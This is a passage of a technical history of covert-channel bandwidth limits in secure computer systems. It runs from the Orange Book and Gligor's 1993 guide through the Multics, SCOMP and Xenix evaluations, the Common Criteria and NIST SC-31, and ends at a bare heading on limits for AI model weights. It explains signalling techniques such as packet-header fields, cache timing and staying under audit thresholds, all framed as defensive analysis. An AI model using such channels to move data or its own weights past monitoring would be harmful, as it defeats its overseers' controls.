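Gligor reached a similar conclusion in the 1993 guide. He compared two kinds of secret, satellite images and encryption keys, to show why no fixed bandwidth limit could suit every site.

At 10,000 bits per second, a channel would release about 18 images an hour, or less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and would take more than three weeks to release them all. The guide called this threat negligible and suggested that the lower limit, *b*, could be 10,000 bits per second or higher. The same reasoning would allow faster channels for larger secrets, such as the weights of an AI model.

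The guide justifies this recommendation partly on the grounds that a later review of the audit log would very likely reveal such a long leak. But the guide's own policy doesn't require a system to audit channels below *b*. A site that raised *b* to 10,000 and then stopped auditing these channels would lose one of the reasons for considering that limit safe.

At 0.1 bits per second, the 64-bit encryption key would leak in under 11 minutes. Gligor instead proposed an upper limit, *B*, of 0.002 bits per second for this example. At that rate the key takes nearly nine hours to send, and it expires after eight, before the attacker has all of it. The limits in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

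Even 0.002 bits per second may be too high. In eight hours, the channel can send 57.6 of the key's 64 bits, leaving about 84 possible keys, which the attacker can try almost instantly. The calculation also holds only if the key is worthless once the session ends. If the attacker has recorded the encrypted messages and the Trojan horse has kept a copy of the key, the channel can deliver the remaining bits later, and the attacker can then read the recordings. The relevant period is therefore how long the messages must stay secret, which may be years.

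### Channels that carry a fixed amount and then close

A *transient* channel transfers a fixed amount of data and then disappears. For instance, High might signal by using up a supply of identifiers that the system never replaces, and it can no longer signal once they run out.

A transient channel has zero capacity, but Gligor told developers to analyze and handle any that could leak a large volume of data. Gligor did not specify what volume counts as large.

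Moskowitz and Kang's example shows that a small leak can be enough. Their channel sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is zero, but it can carry a whole 64-bit key. A long-term average would also understate the danger. If restarting the computer restored the channel, and administrators restarted it once a day, the average would be about 0.001 bits per second. That is half the rate Gligor proposed for protecting such a key, yet the attacker would have the key after one tick.

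In *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, Carrara and Adams (2016) classified systems by this difference. A *fixed-source* system fails if a channel leaks a small, fixed amount of information, as when the secret is a key. A *continuous-source* system fails only if a channel can leak information at a high enough rate for as long as the attacker needs. Carrara and Adams argued that Shannon's capacity is a poor measure of risk, particularly for fixed-source systems, and proposed replacing it with *steganographic capacity*, a measure from the study of hiding messages so that nobody notices them.

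### Which bits leak

A bit rate also does not measure how valuable each bit is. A Trojan horse can read all its victim's files and has unlimited time to select what to send, so a slow channel is likely to carry the most valuable data first. Millen pointed out that an organisation's most valuable information is probably its 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at the guideline's 1 bit per second.

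The satellite images have the same problem. Gligor noted that information about the images' source might have a higher classification than the images themselves. The name of a source could take up a few dozen bits, which a channel of 10,000 bits per second would send in a few milliseconds. The guide suggested that trusted software might have to process this information separately, so that no Trojan horse could reach it. This protects the information without slowing the channel for everything else.

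Proctor and Neumann objected more generally to judging channels by their speed. They doubted that many security officers worried about how quickly an attacker obtained data rather than whether the attacker obtained it at all. They gave the example of a channel that appears to carry one bit per second but is so noisy that only a millionth of a bit per second is usable. A spy would have to wait almost twelve days for the answer to a yes-or-no question, but would still get it. They suspected that developers assumed a spy facing such a wait would turn to blackmail or bribery instead.

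Proctor and Neumann accepted slow channels in two situations. The first is when all the secrets are short-lived, such as tactical military data that is no longer classified by the time it leaks. But if a single yes-or-no answer could do the damage, either that answer would have to stop being secret within a split second or the channels would have to be extremely slow. The second is when the owner can put a price on the data and show that stealing it would cost more than it is worth, or that a system without the channels would be too expensive. They thought that pricing national security information was "foolish and perhaps illegal", so this exception would apply mainly to commercial data.

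### The chance of a correct guess

Later researchers questioned whether Shannon's averages were the right way to measure a leak at all. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring an attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Smith called this chance the secret's *vulnerability*, *V*. It is simply the probability of the most likely value. *Min-entropy* converts it into bits:

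*H*∞ = −log₂ *V*

The *min-entropy leakage* is the amount by which an observation reduces the min-entropy:

leakage = log₂ (*V* after the observation / *V* before it)

Here "*V* after" is an average over everything the attacker might observe. Each bit of leakage doubles the attacker's chance of guessing correctly.

Smith used two simple programs to show how far this measure can differ from Shannon's. Each reads a secret number and publishes an output. For a 64-bit secret whose values are all equally likely, they work as follows:

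- **Program A** publishes the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1.
- **Program B** always publishes the last 9 bits of the secret.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage by Shannon's measure | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Attacker's chance of guessing the secret | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^55 |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

By Shannon's measure, program B leaks slightly more than program A. But B leaves the attacker with about 36 quadrillion possibilities, whereas A reveals the entire secret one time in eight. Shannon's figure for A is low because it is an average. Revealing all 64 bits an eighth of the time contributes 8 bits, and the other cases add only 0.17. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) also gives this total of 8.17 bits.

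This example mainly shows the risk of estimating mutual information for a single mix of secrets, as several of the processor tests described earlier did. It isn't an argument against every capacity calculation, because capacity is the maximum over all possible mixes of inputs, while the 8.17 bits are for one particular mix. Smith proved that if a program makes no random choices and every secret is equally likely, the min-entropy leakage equals the capacity. Both are about 61 bits for program A.

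Capacity and min-entropy leakage can differ on a noisy channel. On Proctor and Neumann's channel with 25 per cent errors, receiving one bit raises the attacker's chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer from 50 to 75 per cent. The min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, but the capacity is only 0.189 bits. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) explained in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that capacity measures only what the attacker can reconstruct reliably, so it underestimates how much an observation improves the attacker's guesses.

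Issa and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker might not want the whole secret. Their measure, *maximal leakage*, is based on whichever fact derived from the secret becomes easiest to guess relative to before the leak. If the maximal leakage is 10 bits, the observation multiplies the chance of guessing any such fact by at most 2^10, or 1,024. For a random 64-bit key, the chance is still less than 1 in 10 quadrillion. For a random four-digit PIN, it could rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. A designer can therefore use the measure to calculate whether a leak that is harmless at one site could be serious at another.

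Measures based on guessing have their own problems, some of which Smith acknowledged. A program C that always publishes all but the last three bits of the secret has almost the same min-entropy leakage as program A. If the attacker can make several guesses, C is worse, because at most eight possibilities remain. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because the attacker can tell when A has revealed the secret and guess only then. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) developed a measure for attackers who can make any number of guesses.

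Turning the leakage from one observation into a rate can also mislead. Testing whether a secret equals a chosen number leaks 1 bit of min-entropy, and so does testing whether it is larger than that number. But ten equality tests can distinguish only 11 groups of possible secrets, while ten well-chosen "larger than" tests can distinguish 1,024. An evaluator who multiplied 1 bit by the number of tests per second would get the same rate for both. Researchers have not settled on a single replacement for Shannon's measure, and *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* refers to a "long standing debate" between the two approaches.

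### The case for a fixed threshold

One reason to keep a limit in bits per second is that there is no agreed alternative. Such a limit is also simple enough to apply before anyone knows what data a system will hold. The Orange Book's evaluators judged products apart from their uses, so they could not have supplied the three values that a small message criterion requires, but they could check a developer's rates.

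A rate is also fairly easy to test. A developer can time the operations a channel uses, and Gligor required these measurements to be repeatable so that independent evaluators could verify them. Maximal leakage can be much harder to estimate from measurements. Issa and colleagues showed that the number of observations needed grows without limit as the rarest input becomes less likely, and that estimation is feasible only if the tester knows a lower bound on that input's probability.

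Because rates share a unit, developers can also use them to compare systems, decide which of many channels to fix first, and check whether a delay has worked. The comparison omits the value of the data and the possibility of combining channels, but it is more informative than saying that both systems have covert channels, which is true of almost any multilevel system.

A threshold also gives the evaluation a stopping point. Without one, a developer would have to remove every channel or justify each remaining one separately, and an evaluator could always ask for more. Proctor and Neumann would have preferred to remove every channel, and proposed an architecture that let different levels share data from a disk server without covert channels. Millen recalled that nobody ever built it, probably because no sponsor wanted to give up the "comforting cliche" that it couldn't be done. The architecture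 may have been workable, but without it evaluators still had to decide which channels to tolerate.

People start treating a simple number as a definition of safety. Proctor and Neumann themselves described the 1-bit-per-second limit on storage channels as something a B2 design had to meet, although the Orange Book only recommended it. They also warned against using standards "as excuses for developing systems with unnecessary flaws".

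A site can reduce this risk by deriving its threshold from the secret it wants to protect. Gligor's limit of 0.002 bits per second is roughly the key's 64 bits divided by its eight-hour life, and a more cautious site could divide a smaller number of bits by a longer time. The result is still one figure that an evaluator can test, but it limits the total leak only if the channel's rate is steady. The evaluator would therefore also need to check how many bits the channel can send in its first few seconds.

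## Channels found in Multics, SCOMP and Trusted Xenix

The Orange Book left so much to judgment that the systems rated under it are the best evidence of what evaluators accepted. According to Van Vleck's history *B2 Security Evaluation*, only two operating systems had a rating of B2 or higher by 1990: Honeywell's Multics at B2 and its SCOMP at A1. Trusted Xenix, the successor to IBM's Secure Xenix, reached B2 later.

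### Multics

Multics was a general-purpose time-sharing system that could serve 300 to 400 users on a large installation. Honeywell added the multilevel rules in the 1970s for the US Air Force, but did nothing then to limit timing channels. The evaluation began in December 1982, eight months before the Orange Book appeared, and ended with a B2 rating on 1 September 1985. Olin Sibert, one of the evaluators, recalled that the Center had made some effort to write the criteria so that Multics could pass. Even so, *Multics Technical Bulletin MTB-662* warned that several problem areas would leave the system in division C unless corrected.

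The developers searched for covert channels by brainstorming. Loepere described how people who knew the system's internals met, went through its mechanisms and proposed ways to signal with each one. They then investigated whether each proposed channel existed, how fast it was and how to deal with it. They also ranked channels by ease of use. A channel that needs an elaborate set-up is easier to notice and tends to be slower.

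The brainstorming session was much less systematic than the methods Gligor recommended in 1993, and evaluators would have found it hard to repeat. However, Honeywell documented the results in a proprietary report dated May 1985.

The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Information Systems Multics MR11.0* (1986) summarizes them. Honeywell had identified 47 potential channels, of which 37 were storage channels, four were timing channels and six turned out not to be channels at all. The rates were engineering estimates that assumed the fastest available processors. The storage channels fell into these groups:

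| Group | Estimated rate (bits per second) | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above 100 | 10 | Closed, or moved to a lower group by adding noise |
| Moderate | 10 to 100 | 8 | Audited or moved to a lower group |
| Small | 1 to 10 | 5 | Audited or documented |
| Trivial | Below 1 | 11 | Ignored |
| Privileged | Not given | 2 | Documented |
| Generic | Not given | 1 | Closed |

The treatments follow Loepere's four bands almost exactly. The report doesn't explain the last two groups, but presumably only administrators or trusted software could use the "privileged" channels.

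Honeywell closed some channels by forbidding the operation that caused them. For example, a process could no longer detect the existence of an object that the multilevel rules barred it from using. Auditing suited slow events such as filling an entire disk pack, or attaching and detaching a shared tape drive. Loepere explained that when a program finds a pack full, it doesn't normally request more space on it immediately, so a run of failed requests in the log looks suspicious.

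For many other channels, Honeywell used a single *bandwidth limiter*, which Loepere wrote. The evaluation report gives the example of a mailbox whose messages Low can't read. Low can still see how many records the mailbox occupies, so High can signal by adding and removing messages. Mailboxes grow and shrink constantly in normal use, so forbidding these changes would make mail unusable, and delaying each one would mostly slow down honest users.

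The limiter instead counted every event that could carry a covert signal, whichever channel it belonged to. After every 100 events in a process, it checked how long they had taken. If they had taken less than a second, it wrote an audit message and delayed the process until its average rate fell below 10 bits per second. A process that produced 100 events in half a second would therefore wait about another nine and a half seconds. Administrators could adjust both figures.

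Unlike delays on individual channels, this design had almost no effect on honest users and limited combinations of channels, which the Orange Book's guideline did not cover. The National Computer Security Center concluded that a process could not send more than 100 bits per second through any combination of the channels.

But a Trojan horse that kept its rate to 99 events per second would never trigger the limiter, and at one bit per event it could leak about a megabyte a day. It might still appear in the log if it used a channel that Honeywell audited separately. The limit applied to each process, so several cooperating processes could presumably leak more. It was also based on one bit per event, whereas Shieh later showed that a single call on Secure Xenix could carry two.

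The developers also tested channels in practice. In Van Vleck's history, one of them recalled writing a tool that sent data from levels such as Top Secret down to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, about the speed of an old teletype. That rate would have put the leak in the fastest of Loepere's bands.

Timing channels received less attention, as the B2 requirements allowed. Honeywell closed some of them, but took no specific action against those in the scheduler and in page control, which moves data between memory and disk. The evaluation report said these channels were "extremely noisy and quite slow" because Multics programs had so little information about the physical machine. That is hard to reconcile with Mullen's demonstration, in about 1976, of a channel that sent text at teletype speed on a busy Multics system by controlling which pages were in memory. Auditing couldn't have helped because,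 as Loepere noted, page faults (requests for data that isn't in memory) are far too common to look suspicious in a log.

Sibert said the evaluators "made a lot of compromises" to finish and relied on Honeywell's promises of future work, especially on testing and documentation. He thought the outstanding issues had included "a bunch of covert channels". Honeywell Bull cancelled Multics in June 1986, the month of the final report, and the promised work never happened.

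### SCOMP

SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, began in 1975 as a secure front end for Multics. Honeywell built it from a minicomputer with an added hardware module that checked every access. Its operating system, STOP, had a small security kernel and 23 other processes that performed trusted functions. Padilla and Benzel (1985), in *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*, reported that the system met all the A1 requirements. Benzel's *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (1984) describes SCOMP as the first commercially available operating system with formal verification, and the first that the Center evaluated against A1's requirements for formal design and verification.

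SCOMP's analysts searched its formal specification with an automated flow tool, which left them with the 68 unproven formulas described earlier. Fourteen of these formulas represented flows that caused covert channels. Gligor gives this count without naming the channels, stating their rates or explaining what Honeywell did about them. The A1 rating doesn't show whether Honeywell removed them, because it required the developer only to justify any channel that remained.

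The count of 14 is also likely to be incomplete because it comes from the specification, and a significant amount of SCOMP's code had no counterpart there. Gligor does not say what proportion.

Software outside the kernel was another weak point. Benzel and Tavilla (1985) wrote in *Trusted Software Verification* that most research had dealt with verifying kernels and that much less was known about verifying trusted software. The Orange Book's highest rating therefore rested on strong evidence about the kernel but weaker evidence about the rest of the system.

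### Secure Xenix and Trusted Xenix

Secure Xenix is the best documented of the three systems, because the researchers who analyzed it published their methods and some of their measurements. They searched its source code, which took two programmer-years by hand. Gligor sorted its storage channels into two basic types:

- In a *resource-exhaustion* channel, High uses up a shared resource or leaves some of it free, and Low tries to obtain some. Examples are the tables of inodes and open files.
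- In an *event-count* channel, High changes the state of a shared resource without exhausting it. Low reads that state directly or infers it from what the system allocates next. The channel through consecutive process numbers works this way.

Delaying error messages works for resource-exhaustion channels. But an event-count channel often produces no error, so the developer has to make the count less informative, for example by assigning process numbers at random.

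Gligor advised developers to make the delays configurable so that administrators could see how much each one slowed the system and adjust them when the same operating system ran on faster or slower hardware. Secure Xenix ran on at least two IBM machines, the PC/AT and the PS/2 model 80, and researchers measured its channels on both.

Multics avoided the upgraded-directory channel by letting users remove a directory that still held files. Secure Xenix couldn't adopt this better solution because existing UNIX programs relied on the system not allowing such removals.

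Gligor's published timings suggest that IBM slowed the channel instead. On the PS/2, removing an empty directory took 0.18 seconds, but a failed attempt took 3.02 seconds. Failed attempts would normally be quicker than successful ones, so IBM probably added a delay of about three seconds, although Gligor doesn't mention one in the calculation.

Gligor calculated this channel's capacity as 0.512 bits per second using Millen's method and 0.572 using the informal formula. The first figure must be too low, because the informal formula gives the rate for equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and a channel's capacity can't be less than a rate it can achieve. Applying Millen's equation to the published timings gives about 0.74. If the delay was exactly three seconds, the capacity without it would have been about 6.5 bits per second. The delay would have reduced the capacity from well above the guideline's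 1 bit per second to just below it.

By contrast, the inode-table channel's rate of 47.63 bits per second applies when there is no delay on the error. It shows how fast a channel could be in an ordinary UNIX design, not in the rated product.

Gligor also proposed a way to decide when a developer may keep a channel. *Fundamental* channels exist under any specification as long as processes share hardware such as a processor or bus. Other channels arise from a particular interface, and the developer may have evidence that changing it would reduce compatibility, function or speed too much. The upgraded-directory channel is one of these. If the developer has no such evidence, Gligor thought the channel was unjustifiable and the developer should remove it, even from a B1 system.

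### The three records compared

| | Multics | SCOMP | Secure/Trusted Xenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | B2, September 1985 | A1, report in 1985 | B2, in the 1990s |
| Search method | Brainstorming by developers, then research on each idea | Automated flow analysis of the formal specification | Flow analysis of the source code |
| Channels reported | 37 storage, 4 timing | 14 from the flow analysis | Resource-exhaustion and event-count channels |
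| Rates | 23 storage channels estimated above 1 bit per second, 10 of them above 100 | Not given by Gligor | 47.63 bits per second for the inode table; 0.512 for the upgraded directory, according to Gligor |
| Treatment | Closing, noise, auditing, documentation and a limiter for each process | Not given by Gligor | Settable delays recommended; directory interface kept |
| Known cost | Little effect on normal use from the limiter; total cost of the evaluation unknown | Not given by Gligor | Two programmer-years for the manual search |

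The number of channels found in each system does not show which system was the most secure. The Multics total depends on which channels its developers thought of, and the SCOMP total depends on what its specification included. A more thorough search would also tend to make a system look worse, because it would find more channels.

The evaluators' standards may have changed between these ratings too. Earl Boebert, who had managed Honeywell's Multics Special Projects office, said in Van Vleck's history that interpretations of the criteria became stricter as the perceived threat grew. A vendor that arrived two years later could face more work for the same rating.

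### Whether the thresholds changed designs

The thresholds could not have shaped the basic design of Multics or SCOMP, because both systems were years old when the Orange Book appeared. Honeywell had asked for SCOMP's evaluation in mid-1982, according to *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1*, a summary of the evaluation.

The bandwidth thresholds changed the finished products. The clearest case is the Multics limiter, which Honeywell wrote while preparing for the rating. It acted when a process exceeded 100 bits per second, the rate that the guideline called high. Honeywell also closed or slowed all ten storage channels above that rate. The apparent delay in Secure Xenix is weaker evidence, because the reason for its length is a guess. Digital's VAX kernel, which never completed an evaluation, offers some further support, as its designers developed fuzzy time while aiming for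 A1.

These were all additions to an existing way of sharing resources. Nobody redesigned the Multics scheduler or the UNIX directory interface to meet a bit rate. Honeywell did rewrite one larger component of Multics, the facility that stored messages. The developers who rewrote it recalled that its access checks were scattered and had too many problems to fix. The evaluation prompted the rewrite, though apparently not because of the covert channel thresholds.

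### How often evaluators accepted faster channels

Of the three systems, only Multics has enough published figures to count the channels above 1 bit per second. Of its 34 storage channels with an estimated rate, 23 exceeded 1 bit per second before treatment. Honeywell audited or documented the five slowest of these, so at least five stayed above that rate in a system the Center rated B2.

The true number of channels exceeding 1 bit per second could be as high as 23. The eight moderate channels could keep their speed if the system audited them, and a large channel that Honeywell moved to a lower group might still have carried up to 100 bits per second. The National Computer Security Center combined these outcomes in its table and gave no rates after treatment. The scheduler and page-control timing channels would add to the total if they also exceeded 1 bit per second.

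For this system, the developers could ignore channels slower than 1 bit per second, but they did not have to remove a channel just because it was faster. The evaluators accepted this reading of the threshold, although the guideline recommended being able to audit channels down to 0.1 bits per second.

### Attacks on rated systems

The Multics evaluation report, Van Vleck's history and Gligor's guide do not describe anyone using a covert channel to steal data from a rated system. The Multics leaks they mention were demonstrations by people who worked on the system.

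One likely reason is that attackers had better options. The evaluators found five flaws in Multics that would each have let a logged-in user take over the system. Sibert wrote a working attack on the first flaw the evening after the team's first day of brainstorming. An attacker who exploited such a flaw could read classified files directly, without needing a Trojan horse to signal a few bits at a time. Honeywell corrected all five, but Marv Schaefer, who worked at the Center, recalled that its senior staff had expected a B2 Multics to suffer more than one successful penetration.

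Attackers also had few targets. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon eventually had six Multics machines, but only two held data at several security levels. Every user of the machines that processed classified data had a clearance, so an outsider couldn't simply log in at a low level and wait for a signal.

The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that the channels were harmless. A leak through the scheduler would have left no useful record, and administrators could turn off the auditing of storage channels. An agency that discovered a leak of classified data would also have had good reason to keep the leak secret.

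Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from the evaluations. The Multics report was available only to US government agencies and their contractors until 2015, when one of the participants obtained permission to publish it. It says that ten channels exceeded 100 bits per second, but not which ten or what their remaining bandwidths were. For details of individual channels, it refers readers to Honeywell's proprietary analysis.

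## What replaced the Orange Book's rule

The US Defense Department cancelled the Orange Book in 2002. By then, evaluators in North America and Europe had moved to the Common Criteria, an international standard still in use. The new standard at first still required a search for covert channels in the most secure products, but it left out the Orange Book's suggested bandwidth thresholds.

Part of this change came from Europe, where France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint criteria known as ITSEC in 1991. An Orange Book class combined a list of security functions with a level of confidence in them, and ITSEC separated the two. The sponsor of an evaluation wrote a *security target*, which described what the product would do and which threats it would counter. The Common Criteria adopted this arrangement and also has *protection profiles*, which set requirements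 for a type of product and can leave blanks for each security target to fill in.

### A search without a limit

Version 2.3 of the Common Criteria (2005) has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A separate family of requirements, called AVA_CCA, covers covert channel analysis:

| Requirement | Kind of search | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_CCA.1 | Informal | EAL5 |
| AVA_CCA.2 | Systematic: structured and repeatable | EAL6 and EAL7 |
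| AVA_CCA.3 | Exhaustive: with evidence that the search plan covers every possibility | No level |

In all three, the developer must search for channels that would violate the product's information-flow policies and estimate their capacity in the worst case. The documentation must explain the methods and describe the worst way an attacker could exploit each channel. It must also list the assumptions behind the analysis, which may include processor speed, memory size and cache size. The evaluator then tests a selection of the results.

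EAL5 is roughly equivalent to class B2, but its search for covert channels isn't limited to storage channels. At the top of the scale, the Common Criteria is less strict than the Orange Book, because EAL7 requires only a systematic search, while class A1 required formal methods for covert channel analysis. A product with no information-flow policy is exempt from the analysis at every level.

AVA_CCA specifies no bit rate. The evaluator has to confirm that the analysis shows the product meeting its functional requirements, so any limit has to come from those requirements. One family of them, FDP_IFF, includes options to limit the capacity of illicit flows, eliminate some or all of them, or monitor those above a certain capacity. These correspond to the Orange Book's choices of slowing, closing or auditing a channel, but whoever writes the security target, usually the vendor, sets the capacity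 and could enter 1 bit per second or 10,000. If the security target leaves these options out, the evaluator has an estimated capacity but no limit to compare it with.

Vendors also had a commercial reason to avoid the levels that required covert channel analysis. Countries recognized one another's evaluations only up to EAL4, according to Nguyen, Levin and Irvine's *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile*. A vendor that paid for the analysis at EAL5 couldn't count on other governments to accept the result.

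### Version 3 and the 2022 edition

Version 3.1, first published in 2006, dropped AVA_CCA and left covert channels to the general vulnerability analysis. According to the foreword of the Common Criteria (2012), the revision aimed to cut activities that "contribute little to the final assurance of a product". That aim applied to the whole standard, so it doesn't prove that covert channel analysis was dropped for this reason.

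In the vulnerability analysis, evaluators judge whether an attacker of a given ability could violate the product's security policy. The assumed attacker has moderate ability at EAL5 and high ability at EAL6 and EAL7. Evaluators consider the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need. A channel's speed is no longer a separate result, but it still matters because a slow channel takes longer to exploit.

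This approach can account for small secrets that a bit-rate limit would not protect. If a single yes-or-no answer would break the policy, evaluators can count even a very slow channel as a successful attack. But the developer no longer has a specific duty to list the channels and their capacities, so a customer who wants to set a limit may have no figures to start from.

The 2022 edition keeps this division. It still has the FDP_IFF options, with their blanks, and it doesn't bring back AVA_CCA.

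### Analyzing a firewall

Pulugurtha (2008), in *High Assurance Evaluations*, described preparing a systematic covert channel analysis under version 2 for a network product such as a firewall. The available guidance was about twenty years old and dealt mainly with operating systems.

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix still worked well, but the shared resources now included the firewall's connection table, its audit records and fields in network packet headers. For example, the receiver ignores the "urgent pointer" in a TCP header unless the sender sets a particular flag, so High can leave the flag off and put secret data in the pointer.

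The methods in Gligor's 1993 guide for calculating bandwidth did not work for covert channels in packet headers. They use the timing of processes on one computer, whereas the bandwidth of a packet-header channel depends mainly on the traffic. For example, the TCP urgent pointer holds 16 bits, so 1,000 packets per second could carry 16,000 bits per second. Pulugurtha needed different formulas for different channels, but found that the guide's worst-case assumptions still applied.

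The Common Criteria also didn't define a covert channel, so it was unclear what to count. Pulugurtha chose Lampson's definition as the broadest. Many researchers would instead classify data in a packet header as information hiding if the sender and receiver are already allowed to communicate. Two analysts could therefore report very different numbers of channels for the same firewall.

Pulugurtha wanted future versions of the Common Criteria to recommend bandwidth methods for each type of product, and suggested that firewall vendors overwrite unused header fields with zeros. This closes the covert channels in those fields, so no one has to set a bandwidth limit for them.

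### The separation-kernel profile

A separation kernel divides a computer into partitions and blocks all communication between them except the flows its configuration allows. The National Security Agency (NSA) began planning a protection profile for these kernels in 2003. The profile (U.S. Government, 2007) was for products that protect highly sensitive information. It was published after version 3.1 of the Common Criteria but followed version 2, so it still required a systematic covert channel analysis, which NSA evaluators had to check.

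The profile required the kernel to limit the capacity of storage and timing channels between partitions, but left the maximum blank. It did not suggest a rate, even though it was for the most demanding customers of the NSA, which had housed the center that issued the Orange Book.

The profile also allowed covert channels to remain. It assumed that the programs running on the kernel would be trustworthy enough not to exploit them, given the data they could access. If a site couldn't tolerate the channels, its programs were supposed to have about the same assurance as the kernel. This avoided much of Lampson's original problem, which was how to run a program that the customer had no reason to trust.

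The limit also depended on a clear policy about which partitions could communicate. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* explains that without one, the covert channel requirements would be "vacuous", since there would be no forbidden flow to look for. The original policy allowed a flow only if the rules for the partitions and for the individual program both permitted it. At the NSA's direction, Levin, Nguyen and colleagues changed the profile so that a program's rule could override its partition's rule.

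The first product certified under the profile was INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel from Green Hills Software. NIAP, the US body that oversees these evaluations, said in its *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) that the kernel could eliminate most covert channels and reduce the rest "to below any desired bandwidth", with some loss of performance. The report did not give the channels' bandwidth at any particular setting.

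The administrator's guide didn't give the mathematical relationship between the settings and the remaining capacity either. Green Hills put most of this information in its covert channel analysis, which customers didn't normally receive, and offered further help under contract. Two customers could therefore run the same certified kernel with very different leak rates, and neither could calculate its own rate from the standard documentation.

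The assurance level was also confusing. NIAP said in 2008 that the product did not technically satisfy any EAL, because the profile used so many requirements of its own. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) listed a later version of the kernel as "EAL 6+".

The profile did not last long. The certificate database sec-certs lists it as archived on 1 September 2011. The NSA blamed "complex commodity platforms" for difficulties with maintaining assurance, scalability, cost and complexity. The kernel certified in 2008 ran on a single card with a PowerPC processor, which was much simpler than a typical workstation. Furgel and Saftig (2016) later edited a European profile for separation kernels in *Multiple Independent Levels of Security*, with a minimum level of EAL5 plus additional requirements. The European profile used version 3.1, which no longer offered AVA_CCA.

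### NIST's optional control

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar approach in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. The control for covert channels is SC-31. As CSF Tools' *SC-31* sets out, an organization that adopts it must identify potential storage channels, timing channels or both, and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Three optional enhancements go further:

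1. Test some of the channels to find out which ones an attacker could exploit.
2. Reduce their maximum bandwidth to "organization-defined values".
3. Measure the bandwidth of selected channels in the system's operational environment.

In the older evaluations, a rate measured on the developer's machine might not apply to the customer's machine. The third enhancement addresses this weakness. But the second enhancement's limit still applies to the identified channels and doesn't explicitly cover their combined rate.

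NIST provides baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. None of them includes SC-31, so an agency can apply every control in the high baseline without looking for covert channels. Any standard that builds on these baselines, as a newer one for AI security does, also omits SC-31 unless it adds the control separately.

There is a reasonable case for making the control optional, since many ordinary systems don't enforce a boundary between security domains. NIST's guidance describes the analysis as meaningful where information could cross such a boundary, as in multilevel systems, or systems that hold export-controlled data and connect to outside networks. The drawback is that an organization won't choose to do the analysis unless it recognizes the need for it.

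### Who sets the number

These later standards keep the duty to analyze covert channels in some form, but they don't set the bandwidth limit. Under SC-31, the organization responsible for the system chooses it. Under the Common Criteria, whoever writes the protection profile or security target chooses it. That may be the vendor, which has an interest in choosing a limit its product already meets.

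Letting each system's owner decide how much covert channel bandwidth is acceptable fits the risk better than one threshold for every system, as Gligor's examples of satellite images and encryption keys showed. The owner also knows who uses the system, how long the data must stay secret and how much delay the users can accept.

The disadvantage is that products are harder to compare. Under the Orange Book, a buyer could ask how many of a product's channels exceeded 1 bit per second, although the book's figures had little justification. When each vendor chooses its own maximum, a buyer can't learn this from the certificate unless the vendor publishes the maximum and the conditions under which it applies. Owners without the expertise to calculate a limit also lost a default.

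Evaluators could make products comparable without a common limit by requiring every vendor to publish its channels' rates at a few standard settings, along with the effect on performance, and letting each owner choose. The vendor of INTEGRITY-178B had already done most of the analysis this would have required. Losing public measurements was therefore a larger loss than losing the limit itself.

### Processor leaks as vulnerabilities

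Since 2018, the best-known leaks through processor timing have mostly bypassed this system of rates and limits. In January of that year, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of attacks on common processors. To save time, a processor executes some instructions before checking whether they should run. If they shouldn't have run, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can make the processor read secret data in this way, then recover the data by timing memory accesses.

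The cache acts as a covert channel in these attacks, but the victim doesn't have to run a Trojan horse. The industry treated the attacks as vulnerabilities. They received entries in the public list of known flaws, and companies released changes to operating systems, compilers and the processors' internal code.

The usual severity score for such flaws is based on how difficult an attack is and how much harm it could do, but it doesn't include how many bits per second the attack can leak. In the original demonstrations, Meltdown read up to about 500 kilobytes per second and Spectre about 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave Meltdown and both original variants of Spectre the same score, 5.6 out of 10.

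The leak rate would have been a poor guide to which attacks needed fixing. NetSpectre, a version of Spectre that works over a network, leaked about 15 bits per hour in its basic form. That is about 0.004 bits per second, slow enough to ignore under Gligor's policy, but fast enough to leak a 64-bit key in a little over four hours.

Many of the patches stop the processor from reading the secret but leave the cache's timing differences in place. Two programs working together don't need the forbidden read, because the high-level one already has the secret and can still send it to the other through the cache. A system with every patch installed may therefore have fast covert channels that nobody has rated.

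In 2021, the programmer Hector Martin found that any program running on Apple's M1 processor could read and write two bits in a register shared by a group of processor cores. Two cooperating programs could use the register to exchange more than a megabyte per second. The flaw was added to the public list of vulnerabilities, but Martin told ordinary users not to worry, since malicious programs on the same computer already had many other ways to communicate. That is sensible advice for a personal laptop, but on a multilevel system the same flaw would allow a serious breach.

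### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Recent revisions continue in the same direction. In 2025, the Common Criteria organization issued corrections and interpretations for the 2022 edition. ISO/IEC (2024) drafted a revision of the part that contains the assurance requirements, which once included AVA_CCA. Its listed publication date is 6 July 2026. NIST's August 2025 update to SP 800-53 focused on software updates and patches, and organizations that adopt SC-31 still have to choose their own limits.

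## Setting a limit from the size of model weights

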